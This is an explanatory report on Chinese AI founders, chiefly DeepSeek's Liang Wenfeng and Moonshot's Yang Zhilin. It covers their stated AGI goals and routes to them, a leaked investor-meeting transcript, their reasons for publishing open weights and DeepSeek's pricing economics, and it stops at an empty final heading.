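# Chinese AI founders who say they are building AGI: Liang Wenfeng, Yang Zhilin and their peers

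## Who are these founders, and where have they stated their views?

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. The best known are Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. People in the industry use the slang term "AGI-pilled" for someone who is convinced that AGI is coming and that building it matters more than other goals, including profit. It is hard to tell whether the term fits these founders, partly because they say so little in public. The longest record of Liang's views is a leaked transcript that his company has not confirmed.

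Both companies build foundation models, large models trained on broad data, on which other people can build many applications. Training and running them takes compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Both companies also publish open weights, meaning that they make a model's core parameters public (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Founders often call this "open source". Outsiders can then run and alter the model themselves, whereas a closed model is available only through its maker's service. However, the weights of Moonshot's newest model fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to Wen Zhou (问舟, 2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, so running it on a home computer is practically impossible.

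The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean merely "general-purpose AI", a system that is useful for many things, so a Chinese writer who promises it may be promising much less than an English reader assumes. The translator of *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with a Peking University scientist that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put into English, chose the weaker phrase, noting that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable AI and not one that resembles human cognition. Another CSET publication, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), uses a stronger definition, in which general AI is the hypothetical state where computers reach or exceed human skills "at most or all tasks".

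There is little doubt that Liang belongs in this group. When his hedge fund named its new AI company in May 2023, it said it would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence", as Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer*.

### The founders and their companies

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University, tried several fields after graduating, and in 2015 founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. High-Flyer bought far more chips than its trading required. It spent about 200 million yuan on a first supercomputer with 1,100 graphics processors, then 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Yu notes that people in the field commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000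 graphics processors.

Liang told her that purely quantitative investing would have needed "just a few cards", and that he had bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. The dates partly support this, since the second machine came before ChatGPT made such purchases fashionable. But they don't show that he was already aiming at AGI in 2021, and he also said one use of the machines was research on financial markets. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) introduced it as a startup that "began as a hobby", an odd description of a company with a billion-yuan computer behind it.

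Yang came to AI through academic research. Caixin Global outlines his career in an AI-generated digest of its profile of him. Born in Shantou in 1992, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he joined Tang Jie's laboratory, and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years. His best-known papers, both from 2019, are Transformer-XL, a method that lets a language model draw on text beyond its fixed window, and XLNet, a way of training language models by predicting words in varying orders. Apple tried to hire him, but he chose to start companies because he thought large firms were too slow at turning research into products.

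Yang's first company, Recurrent AI, raised nearly $100 million. He left in early 2023 to found Moonshot, and five of Recurrent AI's investors began arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that he had started raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the waivers he needed from them. Moonshot released its chatbot, Kimi, that October. Kimi became known for reading very long documents, a problem close to the one in Yang's early papers. For a while the company also tried to attract more users, and it claimed 36 million a month by November 2024. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 then turned investors' attention back to model quality. Moonshot cut its advertising, dropped one model and put its resources into the next, Kimi K2. On this account, Moonshot concentrated on frontier models at least partly in response to a competitor, though Yang presents that focus as a conviction.

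Tang Jie, Yang's former teacher, is a Tsinghua professor and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he recalled that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in two other branches of AI, but stopped both to work on large models. Zhipu grew out of that university research. It publishes the weights of many of its GLM models, sells largely to state customers and is now publicly listed.

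Yan Junjie worked at the computer-vision company SenseTime before founding MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong. It too publishes open weights, most recently for M3.1 Flash in October 2026. Yan's statements about AGI make up a smaller part of the record than those of the other three.

At the end of 2026 Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October and published the weights on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368. Another Anthropic model had reached K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier. American laboratories may have reached it sooner with models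 they kept private, so the real gap is at least three months. Wen reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

DeepSeek is better known but currently in the weaker position. It released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August to try to regain ground on domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). V4.1-Flash followed in September, with 552 billion parameters and open weights. Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests pointed to good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. The newest model appears to be a revision of V4.1-Flash called V4.1-Flash-1017, which Brand and Lambert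 (2026) listed first in their October survey, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. The next generation is so far only a name, "V5", which appeared in three identifiers in the company's public code at the end of October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026).

### The statements

Nearly everything that Liang and Yang are known to have said about AGI at any length comes from a handful of occasions.

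| Date | Speaker and occasion | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang, interview with Waves, an outlet of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr | On the record, questions and answers |
| July 2024 | Liang, second interview with Waves | On the record, questions and answers |
| 2024, 2025, 2026 | Yang, long interviews | On the record |
| 10 January 2026 | Yang and Tang, AGI-Next summit in Beijing | Public talks; in English, Tang's is abridged and Yang's only summarised |
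| 20 May 2026 | Liang, online meeting with DeepSeek's investors | Leaked machine transcript, unconfirmed by DeepSeek |

The Waves interviews are the best source for Liang's views. In the first, which was his first public interview in more than a decade in business, he said, "We're going to do AGI." As of January 2025 he had given no interviews besides these two, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a news report published after he appeared at a government symposium that month. Both interviews predate DeepSeek's fame, so he had less reason then to weigh his words for governments and markets. They are also old for this industry and can't show what he thinks now.

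Yang also rarely talks to the media, and the English record of the AGI-Next summit contains less of his own words than it appears to. Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted the summit, and DeepSeek sent nobody. A Chinese technology blog published a transcript, which ChinaTalk translated and cut to about half its length. The translation reduces Yang's talk, which was full of formulas, to a few paragraphs of summary. These include a remark about why AGI is worth pursuing, but Yang was quoting it from a conversation with his own chatbot.

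### The investor meeting of May 2026

Liang told Waves in 2023 that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, so a company that put research first could hardly raise money from them. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, put that year's round at around 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion), of which Liang himself invested about 20 billion, making him the largest investor. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. Other investors included the technology company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund for the AI industry.

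The investor transcript records the online meeting held for this round. It began to circulate as a PDF in July, two months after the meeting, and spread quickly on Chinese social media. The business site Huxiu printed a full text on 23 July under the title *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026), roughly "Record of Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group". According to an editor's note, speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI tool then tidied it, and nobody marked who was speaking. Huxiu had no recording to check it against, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

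The damage is easy to see. The text starts in the middle of a sentence, and Liang tells a story about the price of a model called "DDCP", which is presumably a garbled product name. Worse, in a passage about giving things up for the common good, he appears to offer "not open-sourcing" as an example of DeepSeek's generosity. Everything around the phrase requires the opposite, so a stray "not" has almost certainly crept in. The missing speaker labels matter most in the last hour, when investors asked questions and one of their remarks could pass for Liang's. (The letters "AGI", at least, appear in English throughout, so the ambiguity of the Chinese term does not arise.)

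Bloomberg could not verify that the transcript is genuine, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The best direct evidence that it is genuine comes from the newspaper National Business Daily, whose reporters took the transcript to an institution that had invested in DeepSeek (李 and 温 [Li and Wen], 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). The institution said that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic, but it is a single unnamed source with a financial interest in the company.

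Reports from before the leak are stronger evidence. On 22 May, two days after the date on the file, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. In June a source told Jiang and Chen that Liang had returned repeatedly to AGI at the online meeting and had no interest in anything that did not make models more intelligent. Fan and Li also cite Bloomberg's own reporting of a pledge to investors to keep developing open-source models on the way to AGI. A forger could have built a transcript around these reports, but it seems unlikely that they would have added 34,000 characters of digression on pricing, chips and staff morale.

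It seems safe, then, to treat the main points of the transcript as Liang's. Individual figures and exact wording are much less reliable, and comparing versions helps only a little. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, hosts a bilingual version with an AI translation of a different Chinese compilation. National Business Daily condensed the transcript to 7,300 characters. All the versions presumably come from the same recording, so a mistake in the original transcription can appear in every one.

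Translation also introduces errors. In 36Kr's English version, Liang speaks of 500 billion yuan where the Chinese text has 五百亿, which is 50 billion. The mistake, which multiplies DeepSeek's funds by ten, is easy to make because Chinese counts large sums in units of a hundred million.

Founders flatter investors, and Liang had reason to make his company sound like a historic undertaking at a fundraising meeting. Yet much of what he told investors would ordinarily be unwelcome to them: he said that profit was not the priority and that a full turn to commerce was very far off. He could set terms because he was providing 40 per cent of the round himself and plenty of others wanted to join. His remarks therefore fit the claim that he means what he says about AGI, though he risked little by making them.

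In late July, after the leak, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending a second funding round. It had been negotiating to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that DeepSeek suspended the deal partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. His reaction is modest evidence that the comments were his.

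The pause had ended by October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion private round, nearly double its initial target, and was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The $15 billion is about ten times the minimum discussed in July.

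## What do they mean by AGI, and how do they expect to reach it?

Liang and Yang both expect AGI to arrive gradually and think it can grow out of today's language models. They differ more on what those models still lack. Liang thinks a model must learn from experience, as a new employee does. Yang argued in 2024 that most of the remaining problems would go away if a model could take in enough text at once. Of the two, only Liang gives a fairly concrete test for AGI.

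### Liang's view from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Liang told Yu (于) that the essence of human intelligence may be language, and that people who believe they are thinking may really be "weaving language" in their heads. If so, a system that learned language well enough would also learn to think, and humanlike AGI could emerge from large language models. He called this a conjecture and said he was most excited to find out whether it was true. DeepSeek would begin with language models, which he thought already had some early traits of AGI, and add vision later.

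He offered no evidence for the conjecture, but his plan doesn't really depend on it. The plan only requires a language model to produce the results of human intellectual work, which it might do even if human thought isn't made of language.

By July 2024 his list of possible routes was longer. In the second Waves interview, which appears in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said AGI could take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He admitted that even his company had no agreed roadmap. It had bet on three areas: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images, sound and other data besides text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go. All three are closed systems in which a program can check the answer, so a model can practise and improve without a human teacher. He thought multimodality and contact with the real world might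 also be necessary.

The focus on mathematics and code has worked well. At the investor meeting in May 2026, Liang said that models had already passed the best humans at olympiad problems and programming. He had meanwhile demoted multimodality to a "component". In his view it, like web search, matters for a product but does not raise the upper limit of intelligence. DeepSeek still planned to build it into later versions of V4.

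What he gave the investors was a more definite order of events. In the transcript that Huxiu (虎嗅网) published, he describes progress as a staircase, in which each step uses everything below it:

1. Language models, which learn to predict text.
2. Chain of thought, the step of 2025, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
3. Agents, the step of 2026, which widen the range of things a model can do.
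4. Continual learning, the ability of a model already in use to keep learning from experience without retraining.
5. Self-improvement, in which a model researches and builds its own successor.
6. Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that can do housework or look after old people.

Liang expects each technique to reach a limit. Chain of thought took models past the best humans in some fields but did not get them to AGI. He thinks agents will eventually solve every problem that agents can solve and still not replace an employee.

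His reason is that nobody can give a model all the background it needs. Liang says a current model already does better than a human if someone describes the problem clearly and supplies all the background and instructions. But an employee who is told to fetch Xiao Wang already knows who he is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for when looking, having learned this in the first two months at the company. A model has to be told all of it.

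Once a model can learn like that, Liang says, it can do everything humans can do, including AI research. This is the weakest step in his argument. A person who has had two months to settle in is useful in one job, and very few people could design a frontier model however long they stayed. His conclusion follows only if models are already better than humans at nearly everything once they have the context. Liang asserts this, but his examples are mathematics and programming, where answers are unusually easy to check.

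Liang uses the word "singularity" for the stage of self-improvement, but says it will be a long, continuous process. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he agreed, but added that progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research, according to the translated questions and answers in The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works. He said this had already begun in a small way. The company wants each model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own staff, so they can build the next one faster, although the models still work alongside people rather than on their own.

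In the same exchange, he defined AGI, leaving robots aside, as a system that can develop the next version of itself. With robots, it should also be able to develop the next robot. This standard is more demanding than being able to replace an office worker.

### Why robots come last, and video not at all

Liang wants to solve continual learning before robotics mostly to save effort. Robotics now takes a great deal of data and manual work, and he argues that models capable of continual learning could do most of the research, so DeepSeek's staff wouldn't have to work overtime. He still regards robots as the company's probable endpoint, because ordinary people need food, clothing and housing, not a computer for its own sake.

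One passage in the English version seems to contradict this order, probably because the transcription software mistranscribed a word. In it, Liang says DeepSeek will solve continual learning first and "general intelligence" afterwards, as if AGI were a separate, later project. The Chinese text also has 通用智能 (general intelligence) there, but Liang goes on to call it tiring, data-hungry and labour-intensive, which is almost exactly how he described 具身智能 (embodied intelligence) earlier in the meeting. He was probably talking about embodied intelligence again and giving another reason to leave robots until later.

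He leaves out video generation for a different reason. He accepts that it is good business but sees no connection with the upper limit of intelligence. He said that companies large and small rushed to build video models after OpenAI released Sora, and that the small ones later dropped them. He is slightly more careful about world models (roughly, systems that learn to predict how an environment will behave). He complained that the term can cover almost anything, and said DeepSeek won't build them either because for now they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, though in 2024 he had accepted that AGI might need contact with the real world.

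The larger difficulty is finding a method for continual learning. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but none that worked yet, and that nobody else in the world had a good method either. He described continual learning as a problem rather than a single technology, so solving it may take several techniques. When someone asked how long AGI would take, he gave no date and did not repeat the earlier estimate of two to ten years. He said that Chinese models would roughly match foreign ones within a year or two, but that this would not be AGI. He also said that a model without continual learning would not deserve to be called next-generation, which sets a high bar for V5.

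All this is in tension with his claim elsewhere in the meeting that DeepSeek was certain to achieve AGI as long as its team stayed together, with only the timing in doubt. Yet he compared research on continual learning to a lucky dip, where anyone can reach in and nobody can say who will draw the prize. By that comparison, keeping the team together improves DeepSeek's chances but doesn't guarantee success.

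### Yang's case for long context

Yang explained his technical views most fully in a February 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, which ChinaTalk published in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He said that AI is "essentially a bunch of scaling laws", meaning the predictable improvement of models with more parameters, data and compute. He argued that nothing else had really worked in seventy or eighty years of research, and that researchers should therefore look for designs worth scaling. In his view, BERT, a popular language model of 2019, was not such a design, because no amount of scaling would have enabled it to write an article.

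He divided the technology of AGI into three levels. The bottom level is scaling and next-word prediction, where he expected all companies to reach similar results. The middle level consists of two unsolved problems: how to represent everything, from a book to a 3D world, in one general form, and how to keep improving once human data runs short. Solving them would make possible the top level, which includes long context, multi-step planning and agents. He thought a newcomer could stand out from OpenAI there.

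Context means the text that a model can take into account at one time. Yang saw the development of language models as a steady increase in context length. A method from about ten years earlier could use around 5 words, later designs 20 and then several dozen, and the transformer, the design behind today's models, several thousand. By 2024 the figure was in the hundreds of thousands. He said that with a context of a billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), today's problems would no longer be problems. He added that a long context is of little use unless the model stays accurate about details, which is what Moonshot meant by "lossless" long context.

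This led him to predict the end of fine-tuning, the practice of training a finished model further on examples from one user or field. A model with a long enough context could read the user's whole history instead. Instructions might grow from 10 words to a million, and the history would personalize the product.

Liang's example of the employee poses a problem for this view. In Yang's view, a company could record those two months and give the record to the model, but Liang thinks that supplying everything is unrealistic. Even with a complete record, reading about a job is not the same as being able to do it. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made a related complaint at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. He said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that models with memory merely recall past events, and that using his name every time doesn't make them seem clever. Still,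 Liang and Yang may disagree less than they seem to, because Liang never says that learning must change a model's parameters, and long context could be one of the several techniques he has in mind.

Yang addressed the shortage of data by comparing AI to a box with two inputs, a power cable and a data cable. The next generation would have to unplug the data cable and learn from synthetic data, which models generate themselves. He thought this was fairly easy for mathematics and code but unsolved for general problems. He expected that in 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would run on data it had produced, and that companies might spend ten times as much on generating data as on training with it. Models a couple of generations beyond GPT-4 could then evolve on their own. Self-improvement was part of Yang's plan two years before Liang described it to investors, though Yang saw it as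 a way around the limits of human data.

### Yang's turn to agents, and AGI as a direction

By 2026 Yang was talking mainly about agents. At AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's summary, he argued that long context and token efficiency together produce stronger agents. Token efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Moonshot had doubled it with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Its K2 model could make two or three hundred tool calls in one task. Long context had been part of Yang's plan since 2024, at first to give a model information about its user, and now also to let it keep track of a long job.

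In a March talk at Nvidia's annual conference, he added a third element, groups of agents working together, according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026). He also said that pushing models further meant rebuilding basic parts of their design, including the attention mechanism, which determines how a model relates the parts of a text to each other. So he still believes in scaling, but he spends much of his time working out which designs and methods to scale.

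Yang has become less definite about the goal. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* quotes him as saying that "AGI may be a direction", not a step that someone climbs to reach AGI overnight. He points out that models already beat 99 per cent of people in mathematics and programming contests, but says such wins come one at a time. He compares AI to the steam engine, where the mechanical breakthrough came quickly but reorganising the economy took a century.

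This view has some merit, since a system can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at the next, and any single date for AGI would be somewhat arbitrary. But it also means that no result could ever show that Moonshot had reached AGI, or had failed to. Liang agrees that the process is gradual but still names two things to look for: a model that learns a job in two months, and a model that builds its successor. In 2024, Yang himself spoke as if there were an endpoint, estimating that "fully realized AGI" would take investment in the tens of billions of dollars.

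### The wider search for a new paradigm

Continual learning was already a common topic among Chinese researchers before Liang's meeting. At AGI-Next, Tang Jie said that a new paradigm would definitely emerge in 2026, and named continual learning, memory and multimodality as candidates. He argued partly on economic grounds, saying that a company could increase its training data from 30 to 100 terabytes, spend one or two billion, and get very little back. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of investment, and expected innovation to come where that efficiency was low. He also noted that universities, which once had almost no chips, could now join the search for a new paradigm.

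Tang disagrees with Liang about multimodality. He considers it part of the main route to AGI because he thinks a model must combine sight, sound and other senses before it can handle long tasks and do a whole job. Tang's forecast for the year was also bolder than any Liang made. Four months later, Liang was still saying that nobody had a working method for continual learning.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, told the same panel that models were already learning on their own in narrow ways. He gave the example of the coding tool Cursor, which retrained its models every few hours on recent user data. He expected gradual change and thought the main obstacle was imagination. Nobody had settled on what would convince people that a model was self-learning, though it might be a trading system that made a lot of money or the solution to a scientific problem that humans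 had failed to solve. He also said that researchers in China prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable, and that continual learning and long-term memory are not yet among them. If he is right, Liang and Tang are taking a risk that is unusual in China.

### Does AGI come first in practice?

For DeepSeek, the best evidence is the business it has turned down. When its chatbot became famous at the Spring Festival of 2025, the company did not spend heavily to keep the new users or try to become the next ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Liang told investors that at one point the company did not even want to maintain the service, but the users wouldn't leave. He called the chatbot and the API, the paid interface through which customers send requests to a model, by-products of work on AGI. A few people run the API, without a sales team or customer service. He ranks specialised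 agents for finance or medicine well below general ones. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that staff are also supposed to spend no more than half their time on assigned work and the rest on their own ideas.

This matches what he said before he had investors to impress. In 2023 he promised to do research and not build applications, and in 2024 he had no plans to raise money. He has behaved in much the same way for three years, which a pitch invented for the 2026 funding round would not explain.

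DeepSeek's choices also have less flattering explanations. It had far less money than ByteDance in 2025 and might well have lost a fight for users. Not building a video generator also saves scarce chips, whether or not a company is pursuing AGI. And much of DeepSeek's work towards AGI is what any seller of models would do. Liang's immediate priority is a coding agent, which customers will pay for. He said that half of his core researchers were labelling data, while work on continual learning needed few chips and no full-time staff. "AGI first" therefore describes DeepSeek's choice of products fairly well, but its daily work much less well.

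Liang also cares about revenue. He thought that sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars in 2026, and that about a billion would cover all the company's costs. In remarks that Li and Wen (李 and 温) also printed, he said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which could support a listed company. When an investor suggested Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, as a model for DeepSeek, Liang rejected the comparison because DeepSeek has to earn its own money. Asked how he would balance research against the stock market, he said he wanted both.

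So far he has hardly had to choose, because better models bring in prestige and customers. The listing that DeepSeek is reportedly preparing for early 2027 could make the choice harder. It would raise money for more chips, but also bring in shareholders who didn't hear his speech about restraint and may object if he passes up a profitable product.

The AGI goal is also a pitch to recruits, and Liang says so openly. He described keeping the team together as the company's only core interest. Share options from the funding round help, but he thinks many people stay because they want to work somewhere that can achieve AGI. He called the vision a competitive advantage over companies that exist to serve customers. The goal can still be sincere. Researchers would presumably notice if the promised freedom never appeared, so the pitch only works for long if the company acts on it.

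Moonshot differs because Yang did not originally claim to put AGI first. In the Overseas Unicorn interview, he called AGI and products two goals, neither a means to the other. He wanted a "super app" that everyone's relatives would use, and he expected advertising to pay for part of it. He also thought that improvement from user data would eventually overtake improvement from larger models, so a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. Moonshot's spending on user growth in 2024 was consistent with these views.

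Yang's other description of himself, in AI Proem's 2025 profile *Moonshot AI's Founder*, is harder to reconcile with this. He calls himself and his team stubborn AGI purists who care more about the long-term vision than about products or short-term profit. Moonshot pulled back from chasing users in late 2024, according to the profile, and that does show he would give up growth for better models. But his bet on consumers was looking expensive by then, and he had already said in 2024 that larger models were still improving language AI far more than user data was.

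Moonshot has since pursued both goals again. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Yang's old university. It is also trying to win office workers as customers. According to a commentary on the investor site Futunn, doing both takes enormous capital, and Moonshot may run out of money before it secures a position in the market. Yang's 2024 account of a company with two goals describes Moonshot better than the word "purist" does, since a purist would probably have left the office market to others, as Liang says he would like to do.

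## Why do they release their models, and how do they see competition with American labs?

Liang and Yang now both publish their models' weights, but only Liang has always argued for doing so. In early 2024, Yang thought a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to give it away.

### Liang's case for open weights

In his 2024 interview with Waves, Liang said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" (ChinaTalk's translation) and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. A year earlier he had told Yu (于) that it was hard for anyone to gain a crushing technical lead quickly, because all language models rest on published papers and code.

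Liang thinks DeepSeek's real protection is its culture and the know-how its researchers build up as they work, which rivals can't download. In his view, the company loses nothing by publishing, and publishing helps it attract researchers because engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. When Waves asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and Mistral, which had both started open and then closed, he said it would not.

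So far he has kept his word. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has released every model since R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, under the MIT licence, so it earns nothing when other companies run these models on their own machines. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, which was slightly less definite than his answer in 2024. He also said DeepSeek publishes the same model it serves to customers.

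Liang also gave the investors a newer argument, about the size of the market. In the transcript Huxiu (虎嗅网) published, he supposes that AI might end up as 10 per cent of the world's GDP and says that no company could keep so much for itself. He argues that a company that wants 5 per cent of GDP will lose to one that is content with 1 per cent, which will lose to one that wants 0.1 per cent, until the share is too small to sustain a company. He calls his policy "restraint" and says it makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI, because it pleases the staff and provokes less resistance from everyone else. But he also said that AI might produce many trillion-scale companies and that DeepSeek would be one of them.

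This is a better argument for low prices than for open weights, since a company could keep its model secret, charge very little and be just as content with 1 per cent. But releasing the weights commits the company to limiting its gains. Liang said a company needs some mechanism for this, and public weights provide one because customers who think the price is too high can go to another host.

The argument also applies better to today's models than to the ones Liang is aiming for. Keeping a model secret brings little benefit while a lead lasts only a few months. But if a model could build its own successor, a short lead might grow, and releasing the model would then mean giving up a much larger advantage.

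### The ten-month rule

Liang claims that open weights don't reduce DeepSeek's revenue as long as its prices are moderate. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. Liang equates this with a sixfold profit but doesn't explain why. Presumably he assumes that the hardware lasts five years, which is six times the payback period. He mentions writing servers off over three or five years, and three years would give a multiple of only 3.6. He leaves out electricity, staff and the cost of training the model, so the true profit must be lower.

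Li and Wen (李 and 温) print the clearest version of what follows from this. An outside host may have costs twenty times as high as DeepSeek's, so it can't compete with a sixfold price, but it could easily undercut a hundredfold one. Suppose that a certain amount of text costs DeepSeek 1 yuan to produce:

| Who serves the model | Result at a price of 6 yuan | Result at a price of 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|
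| DeepSeek, cost 1 yuan | gains 5 | gains 99 |
| Outside host, cost 20 yuan | loses 14 | gains 80 |
| Outside host, cost 4 yuan | gains 2 | gains 96 |

The last row is not Liang's, but it is relevant because he guessed earlier in the meeting that the costs of a company such as Alibaba or Tencent were "several times" DeepSeek's. If that means four times, the company could undercut DeepSeek by charging 5 yuan and still make money. His argument holds only for hosts whose costs are more than six times DeepSeek's, and the hosts he has most reason to fear may have lower costs than that.

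A rich competitor can also sell at a loss. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance then cut the price of its flagship model to match. Liang told Waves that he had never expected anyone to match the price at a loss.

The sixfold figure has some support. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's own analysis from early 2025 put the R1 API's average daily income at $562,027 and its profit margin at 545 per cent, which makes income about six and a half times cost. The newsletter writer Linas treats the match as a sign that the transcript is genuine, but also calls the margin theoretical. A forger could have read the same analysis, so the match is better evidence for the pricing rule than for the transcript's authenticity.

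Liang's idea of a reasonable profit seems to have grown. In 2024 he said DeepSeek's price left only a small margin above cost. At the 2026 meeting someone objected in the on-screen comments that ten months was too profitable, and he agreed there was room to cut the price. He didn't plan to, because everyone could already afford it and a lower price would hardly increase use.

By the same reasoning, he said, doubling the price would nearly double revenue. If his figures are right, DeepSeek is turning down money. Because other hosts' costs are twenty times its own, it could triple its prices before they became a threat. He also said that staff cheered in the company chat after DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been.

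### How Moonshot came to publish its models

Yang argued against open weights in an interview with Tencent News in early 2024. He said open models were behind closed ones and the gap didn't look temporary. Traditional open-source software improved because anyone could contribute, he said, but large model development is centralised, and outsiders often lack the compute to test their ideas. He expected talent and capital to gather around closed models. He thought companies that had fallen behind might open their models to disrupt the market, because those models were already worthless. A few months later, Liang said the opposite about talent.

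Kimi was a closed model at first. Moonshot began releasing its models openly after DeepSeek's cheap open ones became famous, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025). Yang had said that a company in Moonshot's position might do something like this. The turning point was Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. Sacra's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights* calls the release a defensive move. DeepSeek had changed what developers expected on price and transparency, and Chinese businesses wanted models they could run and control themselves.

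He has since given a more positive reason for openness. In March 2026 he predicted that open systems could come to dominate if they matched closed ones in ability, because more developers and distributors would build on them, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He also said that China's willingness to share its models could give it an edge over more closed ecosystems, a welcome message for a state-owned newspaper. His prediction is less of a reversal than it seems, because it depends on open models catching up, which he doubted in 2024.

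Moonshot sells access to its models first and publishes the weights soon afterwards. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within three days because demand exceeded its compute. The company released K3.1 Pro in the same order, access and then weights, in October and November.

The shortage gives Moonshot a practical reason for openness that Liang's pricing argument doesn't cover. When a company is turning customers away, an outside host may just serve the people it couldn't. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models and has a lot to lose, was much more pessimistic, writing that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

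### Is Zhipu's openness forced?

Liang told the investors that Zhipu's openness feels forced and isn't what the company really wants, whereas DeepSeek really wants to be open. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, hosts a copy of the transcript with Zhipu's name replaced by asterisks, but Huxiu's version includes the name. On the evidence above, Liang's description of Zhipu fits Moonshot at least as well. Zhipu's small GLM-6B was one of the earliest open Chinese language models, although companies then tended to give away small models as advertising and sell the large ones.

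In ChinaTalk's translation of the AGI-Next talks, Tang Jie gives a mostly practical account of why Zhipu releases its models. Zhipu opened GLM-4.5 to everyone for coding, and users reported that it couldn't build a *Plants vs. Zombies* game. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments and trained its models in them. Tang mentions neither outside pressure nor a vision like Liang's. He also said that Chinese labs were releasing open models to make themselves feel good while the gap with America might still be widening, because most American models are closed.

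Lin Junyang gave humbler reasons for Alibaba's early releases. His team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for internal experiments, and a junior colleague wanted to release it so that students without much compute could finish their degrees on time. Outside users later pointed out faults the team would not have noticed, such as an image editor that slightly shifted the rest of a picture when it removed a person. But Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and Lin said much of his team's work is closely tied to the company's cloud customers.

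### From originality to compute

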